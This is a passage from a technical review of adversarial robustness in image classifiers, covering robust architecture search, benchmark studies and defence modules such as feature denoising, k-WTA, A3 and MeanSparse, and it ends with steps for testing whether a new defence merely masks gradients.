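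The most robust network, RobNet-free, can use a different cell at every position. To narrow this much larger space, Guo and colleagues sampled 300 networks and measured how much a perturbation changed the relation between each cell's input and output features. They kept the 68 networks with the smallest changes in the last ten cells, fine-tuned them and chose the best. With 5.5 million parameters, RobNet-free reached 52.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.5% for DenseNet-121, the best hand-designed network tested.

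### Differentiable search with a robustness term

Differentiable methods build on DARTS, a search method for ordinary training. Instead of choosing one operation for an edge, DARTS computes all of them and takes a weighted average:

output(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

Here o runs over the possible operations, and αₒ is the learned score of operation o. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights ω on one half of the training images and the scores α on the other half. The final network uses the highest-scoring operation on each edge.

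Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, added a term that favours a flat loss around each image. The search solves

min over α of L(ω*(α), α) + γ · ‖l(x + h·z) − l(x)‖

where ω*(α) are the weights that minimize the training loss for the given α, and l(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The direction z is the sign of that gradient, scaled to length 1. The second term measures how much the gradient changes over a step of size h in the direction an attacker would take. A large change means that the loss curves sharply.

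Curvature in the loss helps an attacker for the same reason as the curvature that Singla and colleagues measured in activation functions. Let g be the input gradient and λ the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. If g points along the most curved direction, then to second order the worst ℓ2 perturbation of length ε raises the loss by

ε‖g‖ + ½ε²λ

This argument assumes that g and the most curved direction line up. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements on CIFAR-10 in which this alignment rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, where 1 is perfect. AdvRush measures curvature in a supernet trained on clean images, where the assumption is weakest.

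Mok and colleagues ran the search for 50 epochs without the curvature term and 10 with it, and never trained the supernet adversarially. They then trained the chosen network with 7-step PGD and measured 50.05% robust accuracy, compared with 46.8% for the network that DARTS found.

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, subtract a robustness measure γR from the loss instead. One version of R is a certified lower bound, a perturbation size that provably cannot change the prediction. Because its gradients are slow to compute in a large space, they also give a cheaper version based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the K class scores with respect to the pixels:

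R = −(δ/N) · Σᵢ (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Jₖ(xᵢ)‖

Jₖ is the row for class k, δ is the size of the perturbation, and N is the number of images. For ℓ∞ attacks, ‖Jₖ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. To first order, a perturbation of size δ changes the score of class k by at most δ‖Jₖ‖.

*Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) argues that curvature and Jacobian norms track robustness poorly and that a search should minimize the adversarial loss directly. Mok and colleagues had tried this, but the resulting cells reached only 46% to 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.1% for AdvRush. They suspect that fitting clean and perturbed images alternately disrupts the search. The weaker cells were also smaller, with 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters compared with 4.2 million for AdvRush, so size may explain part of the gap.

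### Different cells at different depths

ARNAS, which Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) introduced in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, searches on the adversarial loss. It also changes the search space. DARTS repeats one cell throughout the network, apart from two reduction cells that halve the resolution. Huang, Wang and colleagues had found that depth and width affect robustness differently in different stages, and Ou and colleagues extended this idea by using different cells in different parts of the network. Their "accurate" cells occupy the first two thirds and their "robust" cells the last third. The number of channels doubles at the first reduction but not at the second, so the last third is half as wide as in the usual design.

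The supernet's weights minimize the adversarial loss, while the scores α must lower both the clean loss and the adversarial loss. A fixed weighting of the two can lower one at the expense of the other. ARNAS recomputes the weighting at every step. If g₁ is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to α, and g₂ that of the adversarial loss multiplied by 0.1, the search follows

w · g₁ + (1 − w) · g₂, with w = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

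and limits w to the range from 0 to 1. This gives the shortest vector that any such average of g₁ and g₂ can produce. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2). Then w = 0.8 and the search direction is (0.8, 0.4). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

The ARNAS network reached 85.9% clean accuracy and 52.7% robust accuracy with 4.5 million parameters, but it needs 1.27 billion FLOPs, almost twice as many as AdvRush. About half of the reported advantage of the wider WRN-34-R came from extra compute, and the lead of ARNAS may have a similar explanation.

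### What exhaustive testing found

Two datasets cover every network in NAS-Bench-201, so they can show how much robustness a search could gain. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked the 6,466 networks after ordinary training, using one-step attacks, PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size. Among networks with the same number of parameters, mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%, so the arrangement of a cell can greatly affect robustness.

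These differences are weak evidence about adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained the same networks against 7-step PGD and compared the CIFAR-10 rankings. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation (1 means an identical order) between each measure and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training.

| Measure | Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
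| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary | 0.970 |
| One-step attack accuracy | Ordinary | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Ordinary | 0.382 |

After ordinary training, clean accuracy predicts the robust ranking of networks far better than PGD accuracy does. This is probably because PGD at 8/255 reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to near zero, so their order is mostly noise. Jung and colleagues found that scores based on the Jacobian and on curvature also ranked networks well only at small perturbation budgets.

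The high correlations partly reflect the breadth of the space, which includes cells with few or no convolutions that do badly on every measure. Accuracy under a one-step attack ranged from about 40% to 70%. Near the top, clean and robust rankings agree less. To see what this costs, Wu and colleagues ran three search strategies 100 times each, with 150 networks tried per run:

| Strategy | Robust accuracy when scoring by clean accuracy (20-step PGD, %) | Robust accuracy when scoring by PGD accuracy (20-step PGD, %) |
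|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Evolutionary search | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Local search | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| Best network in the space | 48.2 | 48.2 |

Random search tried 2.3% of the networks in this space and found one within 1.1 points of the best. Scoring networks by robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy gained at most 0.3 points. The ten best networks are similar, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one, much like a residual block.

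### Ranking networks before training

Wu and colleagues also proved results about which networks will do well, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two images, the NTK is the dot product of the network's output gradients with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇θ f(x), ∇θ f(x′)⟩

For two images, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a weight update made for one also changes the output for the other. In very wide networks, the NTK barely changes during training. The squared training error after time t is then at most exp(−λt) times its initial value, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of NTK values for all pairs of training images.

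If two images have gradients of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and at t = 10 the bound still allows 37% of the initial error. If the dot product is 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 and the bound is under 1%. Networks that respond very similarly to different images are slow to learn different labels for them.

When a network is trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial losses, the theorem's guarantee for clean accuracy depends on a combination of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at clean images and the NTK at adversarial images. The guarantee for robust accuracy depends on a combination of the NTK at adversarial images and the NTK at images to which the adversarial noise has been added twice. The theorem covers searches over activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes in residual networks with fully connected or convolutional layers.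 Each guarantee improves as the smallest eigenvalue of its combined kernel increases, which suggests ranking networks by their NTK before training.

Feng and colleagues built a score that multiplies exp(λ̄t) by AdvRush's curvature measure and negates the product, where λ̄ is an average of NTK values at the initial weights and t is a constant. In the theory, the exponent contains the smallest NTK eigenvalue at adversarial images, with a negative sign. Feng and colleagues used the clean NTK with a positive sign instead, because they had observed that networks with a larger clean NTK were less robust. Since this substitution rests partly on observation, the score has weaker support than a theorem would give it.

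Feng and colleagues tested the score on 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS space. Its Kendall rank correlation with robustness was about 0.3, so it ranks two randomly chosen networks correctly about 65% of the time. The best of seven older scores reached 0.23. An NTK score designed to predict clean accuracy had the strongest negative correlation, which they attribute to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues found almost no such trade-off across NAS-Bench-201, perhaps because it appears only among networks of similar quality.

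The score favours cells without skip connections, although Feng and colleagues expect such cells to train poorly. Still, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 random cells gave a network with 50.0% robust accuracy. This search took 0.017 GPU-days (about 25 minutes), while earlier robust searches in their comparison took 0.2 to 4 GPU-days.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

The table combines CIFAR-10 results listed by Ou and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues for models trained with 7-step PGD. PDARTS refines DARTS, RACL limits the Lipschitz constant during its search, and ABanditNAS gradually discards operations that seem unlikely to help.

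| Network | Search target | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 11.2 | – | 84.1 | 43.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 7.0 | – | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| DARTS | Clean accuracy | 3.3 | 547 | 85.2 | 46.8 |
| PDARTS | Clean accuracy | 3.4 | 551 | 85.4 | 48.5 |
| DSRNA | Robustness | 2.0 | 336 | 80.9 | 44.9 |
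| RACL | Robustness | 3.6 | 569 | 84.0 | 48.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | Robustness | 3.4 | 556 | 85.6 | 50.0 |
| RobNet-free | Robustness | 5.6 | 800 | 85.0 | 48.6 |
| AdvRush | Robustness | 4.2 | 669 | 85.6 | 49.3 |
| ARNAS | Robustness | 4.5 | 1,270 | 85.9 | 52.7 |
| ABanditNAS | Robustness | 5.2 | 794 | 90.6 | 16.0 |

(The published FLOPs for the two hand-designed networks are implausibly low. For ResNet-18 the figure is 38 million, but the layer sizes of the usual CIFAR version imply about 555 million.)

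Searching for robust architectures adds little at equal size and compute. PDARTS, which optimizes only clean accuracy, is within 0.1 points of RACL and 1.5 points of the network that Feng and colleagues found. The larger gains came with more parameters or FLOPs. Some of the differences are also no larger than the variation between teams' results. For example, AdvRush has 49.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy here, but Mok and colleagues reported 50.05% and 87.3%.

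The searched networks' wide lead over ResNet-18 is measured against a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 with ReLU to 51.4% robust accuracy, 8 points higher than in the table and above every searched network except ARNAS. Their recipe might also improve the searched cells, so the table doesn't show which design is better when both are trained well. RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 is also smaller here, at 1.1 points under AutoAttack, compared with 5.1 points under PGD in Guo and colleagues' tests.

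Guo and colleagues also compared networks of nearly equal size. They enlarged one of their searched networks to 33.4 million parameters and trained it with the same recipe as WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million. The searched network reached 50.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 46.9% for WRN-28-10, but its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. This is better evidence for search than the comparison with ResNet-18, although it uses only PGD. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which searches for compressed networks, also adjusts the number of cells and channels in AdvRush and RACL to match complexity before comparing.

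### The attack used for scoring

ABanditNAS shows why the choice of attack matters when a search scores candidates. Its network has the highest clean accuracy in the table and kept 81.3% accuracy under a one-step attack, 19 points more than any other network. Its accuracy fell to 50.5% under 20-step PGD, 45.7% under 100-step PGD and 16.0% under AutoAttack. A search that used a one-step attack would have ranked this network first.

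The near-perfect agreement between one-step and PGD rankings in NAS-Bench-201 holds only for ordinary cells made of convolutions, pooling and skip connections. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scores each candidate on four attacks with full access to the network and one that transfers images from another network. This protects against gradient masking only if at least one of the attacks still works when the candidate's gradients are misleading.

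### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Most teams search on CIFAR-10 and hope that the cell they find also works on larger images. Wu and colleagues found that cells ranked very similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet, but that version's images are only 16×16 pixels.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared networks found by architecture search with hand-designed ones, all trained without adversarial training. According to the summary in *Efficient Multiplayer Battle Game Optimizer for Adversarial Robust Neural Architecture Search* by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2024), the searched networks were more robust to small attacks on small datasets and simple tasks, but hand-designed networks tended to be more robust as the dataset or the difficulty of the task grew. This reversal may not hold for adversarially trained networks, because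 robustness after ordinary training predicts robustness after adversarial training poorly.

Guo and colleagues tested one of their CIFAR-10 cells on full-size ImageNet, using a fast form of adversarial training at 4/255:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 60.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
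| RobNet-large | 12.8 | 61.3 | 37.2 | 37.1 |

The searched network, RobNet-large, was more robust than a network with over four times as many parameters but had 3.2 points lower clean accuracy. The extra 90 attack steps lowered the accuracy of both ResNets by about a point but barely affected RobNet-large. Either the attack had converged or the gradients had stopped being useful, and PGD results alone are not enough to determine which.

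Later evidence of transfer between datasets is weaker. Feng and colleagues compared four searched networks on ImageNet but included no hand-designed network. Accuracy under 20-step PGD ranged from 9.7% to 12.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset, their cell reached 15.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with 22.7% for PDARTS, although their cell had been more robust on CIFAR-10.

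## Modules added to the network as defences

A designer can keep a standard network and add a module meant to weaken the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. The module can raise measured robust accuracy by making the network's decisions more stable, or merely by making adversarial examples harder for an attack to find. Tests with standard attacks often don't distinguish these effects, so the gain tends to shrink under attacks designed for that module.

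### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) began *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* with pictures of feature maps, the grids of values that convolutional layers produce. A perturbation that is hard to see in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers. In the middle of a ResNet-50, an attacked image strongly activates regions unrelated to the object. The evidence for this noise is visual, and they found it hard to measure across networks because inserting a module and retraining changes the size of all the features.

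Their denoising block takes a feature map x, where xᵢ is the vector of channel values at position i. For each position it computes a weighted average over all positions, an operation called non-local means:

yᵢ = (1/C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Positions that resemble position i get a larger weight f, and C(x) normalizes the sum. There are two main versions:

- In the Gaussian version, f = exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ)/√d), where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, d is the number of channels and C(x) is the sum of the weights. These are the softmax weights of a transformer's attention.
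- In the dot-product version, f = xᵢᵀxⱼ and C(x) is the number of positions, so the averaging has no learned parameters.

A learned 1×1 convolution W then processes the average y, and a residual connection adds back the input x to keep the original detail, so the block outputs x + Wy. Suppose ten positions show the same patch of sky, with a true value of 1 in some channel, and the attack has raised one of them to 2. With equal weights, the average is 1.1 at every position. If W multiplies it by 4, the block outputs 5.4 at the nine unaffected positions and 6.4 at the attacked one. Without the attack, it would output 5 everywhere, so the error at the attacked position falls from 100% of the correct value to 28%.

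The main experiment put one block at the end of each of the four stages of a ResNet-152. It used the same 16/255 budget, training attack and random target classes as Xie and Yuille's depth experiments on ImageNet, and the test attack used gradients computed through the blocks.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | 2,000-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best, Inception-v3 | – | 27.9 | – |
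| ResNet-101 | – | 49.7 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The denoising network doubled the earlier record, and 24.6 points of the 27.8-point gain came from adversarially training the plain ResNet-152. The denoising blocks added 3.2 points under the short attack and 3.4 under the long one. Xie and Yuille's change to batch normalization improved the plain network by almost as much, 3.0 points under the long attack.

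Xie and colleagues also tested whether the extra parameters explained the gain. In one control network, they replaced each denoising block with a "null" block that kept only the 1×1 convolution and the shortcut. In another, they added four ordinary bottleneck blocks instead. Every denoising operation, including plain 3×3 mean and median filters, gave higher accuracy under PGD than both controls. The null block has as many parameters as the mean, median and dot-product versions, so capacity is not the main reason they did better.

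Removing the block's 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the shortcut the network did not train. After ordinary training, by contrast, the blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

The local filters looked less effective against black-box attacks, which have no access to the network. The test used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with a perturbation limit of 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. The plain network scored 43.1%, the null block 44.1%, local filters between 43.6% and 44.4%, and non-local averaging 46.2% to 46.4%. Adding blocks after every residual block raised accuracy to 49.5%. A larger network with such blocks also won the 2018 competition, scoring 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks, ten points ahead of the runner-up. Its accuracy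 under 100-step PGD was only 40.4%, below that of the ResNet-152 with four blocks, so the competition result is weak evidence of robustness to attackers who know the weights.

The gain hardly changed between 10 and 2,000 attack steps, which is fairly good evidence that the blocks do not mask gradients. But the attack used random targets, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The gain is close to the zero to two points that attention added in the later ImageNet comparison between ViT-S and an isotropic ConvNeXt.

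### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to hide adversarial examples instead of removing them. Their module, k-WTA, replaces ReLU throughout the network. It takes all N output values of a layer, across channels and positions, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

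The sparsity ratio γ is the same in every layer and sets k = ⌊γN⌋. Networks with γ below about 0.2 are slow to train, so the developer starts with a larger ratio and lowers it in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

Suppose a layer produces the values 3, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.5, and the activation keeps the k = 2 largest and sets the rest to zero. The output is (3, 2.00, 0, 0). If a perturbation lowers the second value by 0.02, the output becomes (3, 0, 1.99, 0). When the next layer multiplies this by its weight matrix, the second column's contribution is gone and the third column's appears at full size. The next layer's output can therefore change by a large amount, however small the perturbation. ReLU's output is continuous, although its slope jumps at zero.

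Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are dense when layers are wide. Take a layer of width l with random Gaussian weights and an input x of dimension m, and move x sideways by a distance d with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β. (Moving along x only rescales all the values, which leaves the winners unchanged.) If

l ≥ Ω( (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)) )

then the set of winners changes with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. The width this requires is far beyond practical networks. For a CIFAR-10 image m is 3,072, and with γ = 0.1 and a perturbation a tenth as long as the image, the right-hand side is about 46 million before the unknown constant. The largest layer of a CIFAR ResNet-18 has 65,536 values. Measured losses were nevertheless very jagged around each image, so the theorem probably describes the right effect with a poor bound.

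Training still works because the loss changes much more smoothly with the weights than with the image. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images activate almost separate sets of units, so a weight update changes few of these activation patterns, and averaging over many images smooths out the remaining jumps.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The transfer attack used images generated on a separate VGG-19 network. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack tried, including two not shown separately.

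| Training | Activation | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) | Transfer (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.3 | 27.9 | 62.6 | 13.1 |
| Min-max objective | ReLU | 83.5 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 43.6 |
| Min-max objective | k-WTA | 78.9 | 51.4 | 64.4 | 73.4 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 70.6 | 49.8 |
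| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6 | 55.0 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 55.0 |

Replacing ReLU with k-WTA reportedly raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points with the min-max objective and 5.2 with TRADES, but other results gave reason to doubt these gains. The Carlini–Wagner attack was stronger than PGD against the ReLU network trained with the min-max objective. Against the k-WTA version, accuracy was 13 points higher under Carlini–Wagner than under PGD, which suggests that the discontinuities in k-WTA hindered the attack. Under the transfer attack, which needs no gradients from the target, the advantage of k-WTA after adversarial training was only about two points.

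Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken earlier defences by substituting a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Xiao and colleagues argued that this approach would fail against their defence because the approximation error would build up from layer to layer. They also pointed out that gradient attacks remained stronger than transfer attacks, so one of the usual signs of gradient masking was absent.

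Tramèr and colleagues chose to re-test k-WTA because it masked gradients on purpose, and its success would have contradicted the view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They broke it, along with twelve other defences. A jagged loss can still have a clear slope over a wider neighbourhood, so an attacker does not need the exact gradient at one point. The attacker can estimate the slope by comparing the loss at many random points near the image and averaging the differences. The accuracy in the table overstated the model's robustness because the original attacks missed adversarial examples that were within the budget.

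### Suppressing and rescaling channels

Several later modules keep the activation function but rescale individual channels. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which Yang Bai, Yuyuan Zeng and others published in 2021, identifies the channels that seem to carry fragile features for a given image and suppresses them. Squeeze-and-excitation also weights each channel separately for each image, but it learns the weights without singling out fragile features.

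Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, introduced A3, which turns channels down without removing them. A ResNet-18 has one such module, after its last stage. It receives activations z with C channels and returns activations of the same shape:

1. Average each channel over all positions and multiply the C averages by a learned C×C matrix, which gives one score per channel.
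2. Convert the scores into a mask m with values close to 0 or 1, using the Gumbel-Softmax function, a differentiable stand-in for a yes-or-no choice that includes random noise.
3. Add up the absolute activations over all channels to get s₁, and over the masked channels to get s₂.
4. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁) and then Scale = f · m + (1 − f) · (1 − m).
5. Output z · (1 − Scale).

If s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 200, f is 0.77, and the module multiplies the masked channels by 0.23 and the others by 0.77. Because Scale always lies between 0 and 1, no activation changes sign or grows in magnitude.

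During training, A3 also produces an amplified version, z · (1 + Scale), as a bad example. One loss penalizes the network whenever the attenuated version of an attacked image has a higher cross-entropy than the amplified version. Another pulls the attenuated scores for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified scores. At test time the network uses only the attenuated version. The module adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18 and increases its compute by 0.4%.

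Gonçalves and colleagues report a gain of 4.99 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured it with their own ensemble, which counts an image as correct if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under each of four attacks: a one-step attack, 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 3.00 points. None of these attacks targets the design of A3. The table includes results for the same trained network with the module switched off at test time.

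| Attack | Plain ResNet-18 (%) | Trained with A3, module off (%) | Trained with A3, module on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| 20-step PGD | 49.1 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| 100-step PGD | 47.5 | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.2 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| Their ensemble | 46.1 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| AutoAttack | 44.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 |

Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under 100-step PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so most of the AutoAttack gain comes from how the extra losses change the rest of the network. The histograms are consistent with this, since the features of attacked images already differ from those of clean images before the module acts.

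The gap between accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack grew from 3.2 points without A3 to 9.7 with it. This strongly suggests that the module makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker. A3 replaces the top-k selection of k-WTA with a differentiable mask to avoid this problem, but a differentiable function can still have a misleading gradient. Replacing the soft mask with a hard threshold lowered accuracy by 6.9 points under 100-step PGD but by only 0.5 under AutoAttack. If the random noise in the mask stays on at test time, an attack would also have to average over it.

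The table gives gains over the plain network for earlier modules re-tested in the same ResNet-18 with the same training. CIFS and FSR work on channels or features judged fragile, FPCM rebalances low and high spatial frequencies, and EMFF combines features from several layers according to their estimated uncertainty.

| Module | Year | Gain under 20-step PGD (points) | Gain under AutoAttack (points) |
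|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 2021 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| CIFS | 2021 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| FSR | 2023 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| FPCM | 2023 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| EMFF | 2025 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| A3 | 2026 | +9.5 | +3.0 |

CAS appears to improve accuracy slightly under PGD and reduce it slightly under AutoAttack. The loss was larger with TRADES training, where AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.0% to 45.1%. CAS's inventors may have trained it better than a competitor did, but a difference in training isn't necessary to explain why it gains under one attack and loses under the other.

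The plain ResNet-18 in these comparisons is also weak. Yu and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet-18 that is four points more robust under AutoAttack than the network with A3. A3 did help the larger WRN-34-10, raising it from 48.2% to 51.6% with min-max training and by 2.1 points with TRADES. Nobody has yet shown that A3 improves a network trained with a strong modern recipe.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Sajjad Amini and others published in 2024, acts on a network that has already finished adversarial training. For each channel it needs the mean μ of the channel's values and a threshold T. A value h then becomes

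h′ = μ if |h − μ| ≤ T, and h′ = h otherwise

With μ = 1 and T = 0.2, a value of 1.15 becomes 1, while 1.3 stays as it is. The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the class but give an attacker many places to make small changes. A perturbation that moves a value only within the band from μ − T to μ + T has no effect on the following layers.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* is a WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, at 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. Without MeanSparse, the WRN-94-16 has 73.71% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. MeanSparse is added after training, so the two versions can be compared using the same weights, which would rule out differences in training data or optimizer as causes of the 1.6-point gain in robust accuracy.

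Some of the gain may come from gradient attacks failing to push values out of the band. Inside the band the output is constant, so its slope is zero and no gradient passes back through that unit. At the edge of the band the output jumps, as it does in k-WTA. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients but is usually much weaker than a gradient attack that works. To test for the problem directly, an attack could run the real module forward but treat the slope inside the band as 1 on the backward pass.

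### Noise and bilateral filtering

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, put their module in front of the network. It takes the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to every colour value and then smooths the result with a chain of bilateral filters, which average neighbouring pixels but preserve edges:

output(p) = (1/W) · Σ_q I(q) · G_s(‖p − q‖) · G_r(|I(p) − I(q)|)

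Here I(p) is the value at pixel p, q runs over its neighbours, and W makes the weights sum to 1. G_s is a Gaussian function that gives more weight to nearby pixels, and G_r is one that gives more weight to pixels with similar values. In most of the filters G_r has a width of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a neighbour that differs by 0.1 gets 14% of the weight of an identical one, and one that differs by 0.2 gets almost none. The largest model used 20 filters in training and 100 at test time. The stated noise variance of 0.032 corresponds to a standard deviation of 46 on the 0-to-255 scale, almost six times the attack budget.

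One theory for combining a filter with added noise treats the set of adversarial examples around an image as a region of fixed volume whose shape can vary. An ideal filter pulls a perturbed image back towards the original, so it fails when a thin filament of the region reaches close to the image. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin filament but fails when the region is a thick ball. Combining the two should therefore cover more cases than either does alone. The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does.

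On CIFAR-10, a network trained without adversarial examples had 0.2% accuracy under a gradient attack with perturbations of about 8/255. Adding filtering alone raised accuracy to 1.0%, noise alone to 25.5%, and noise followed by filtering to 36.5%, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. An attack that averaged its gradient over the noise reduced the combination's accuracy to 18.9%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the combination was no better than noise alone.

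Stalder and colleagues then added the module to wide residual networks trained with TRADES and generated images. The last two columns give results under the standard AutoAttack and the version that averages gradients over random draws (expectation over transformation).

| Network | Generated images (millions) | Plain, AutoAttack (%) | With module, AutoAttack (%) | With module, averaging AutoAttack (%) |
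|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 1 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 62.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 | 61.6 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 | 64.4 | 73.1 | 70.9 |
| WRN-82-12 | 150 plain, 50 with module | 71.4 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

The headline result, 74.32% for WRN-82-12, is 0.6 points above the best unmodified network, WRN-94-16, at 73.71%. Under the averaging attack, it is 0.7 points below that network. The averaging figure is fairer because standard AutoAttack is designed for deterministic networks.

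Most of their robust accuracies are exact multiples of 0.04%, which suggests a test on 2,500 images. The standard error would then be about 0.9 points, too large to establish either difference. Clean accuracy differs more clearly, at 90.1% for the network with the module and 93.7% for WRN-94-16, but the network with the module used only about 35% as much training compute. This lower compute is the better argument for the module, if the averaging attack is strong enough.

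The attacks that Stalder and colleagues ran on their module may have been too weak to measure its robustness. In a PGD test, they averaged over only two noise draws per step, which is few for such strong noise. They also built an attack for the module that leaves out the noise and searches for the perturbation using the filtered image alone. They justify this by saying that the noise has a mean of zero, so the filtered image is the module's average output. That would be true of a linear filter, but a bilateral filter is not linear, and noise this strong changes which neighbouring pixels it averages. The attack therefore optimizes against an image that the network will not typically see.

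Under this custom attack, the module still improved WRN-28-4 and WRN-28-10 by at least 5.5 points at the usual budget, but its much larger advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter masks gradients at those budgets. Gradients must also pass through a long chain of 100 filters. Unreliable gradients would also weaken the attack used in training, so Stalder and colleagues suggest using their custom attack in adversarial training.

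The module's gain is also somewhat uncertain because the plain baselines differ. Stalder and colleagues could not quite reproduce published accuracies even with identical hyperparameters. Their best plain WRN-28-10 reached 64.4%, while Wu, Song and colleagues list 67.3% for that network with generated images. Against the higher baseline, the module's gain under the averaging attack would be 3.6 points instead of 6.5.

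### A test for a new module

A developer who wants to know whether a new module makes a network more robust could proceed as follows.

1. Train the plain network and the modified one with equally tuned recipes, and check that the plain one matches good published results for its size. Train a control as well, with the same number of added parameters but without the module's special operation, as in the null block for feature denoising.
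2. Test the modified network with the module on and off, using the same weights. If AutoAttack accuracy barely changes, the gain comes from training, and the module could be left out at test time.
3. Attack with several losses, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. A gain under PGD several times as large as the gain under AutoAttack points to masked gradients.
4. For a random module, average the attack's gradient over more and more draws at each step, until doubling the number no longer lowers accuracy.
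5. Write an attack for the module itself. Replace flat, jumping or very long computations with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only, and check the approximation against the module's real output. Add an attack that uses only the network's scores, and one that transfers images from the plain network.
6. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and hold the plain network to the same rule. Then repeat the training with different random seeds, because a remaining gain of half a point may be noise.

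## Pruning and quantization of robust networks

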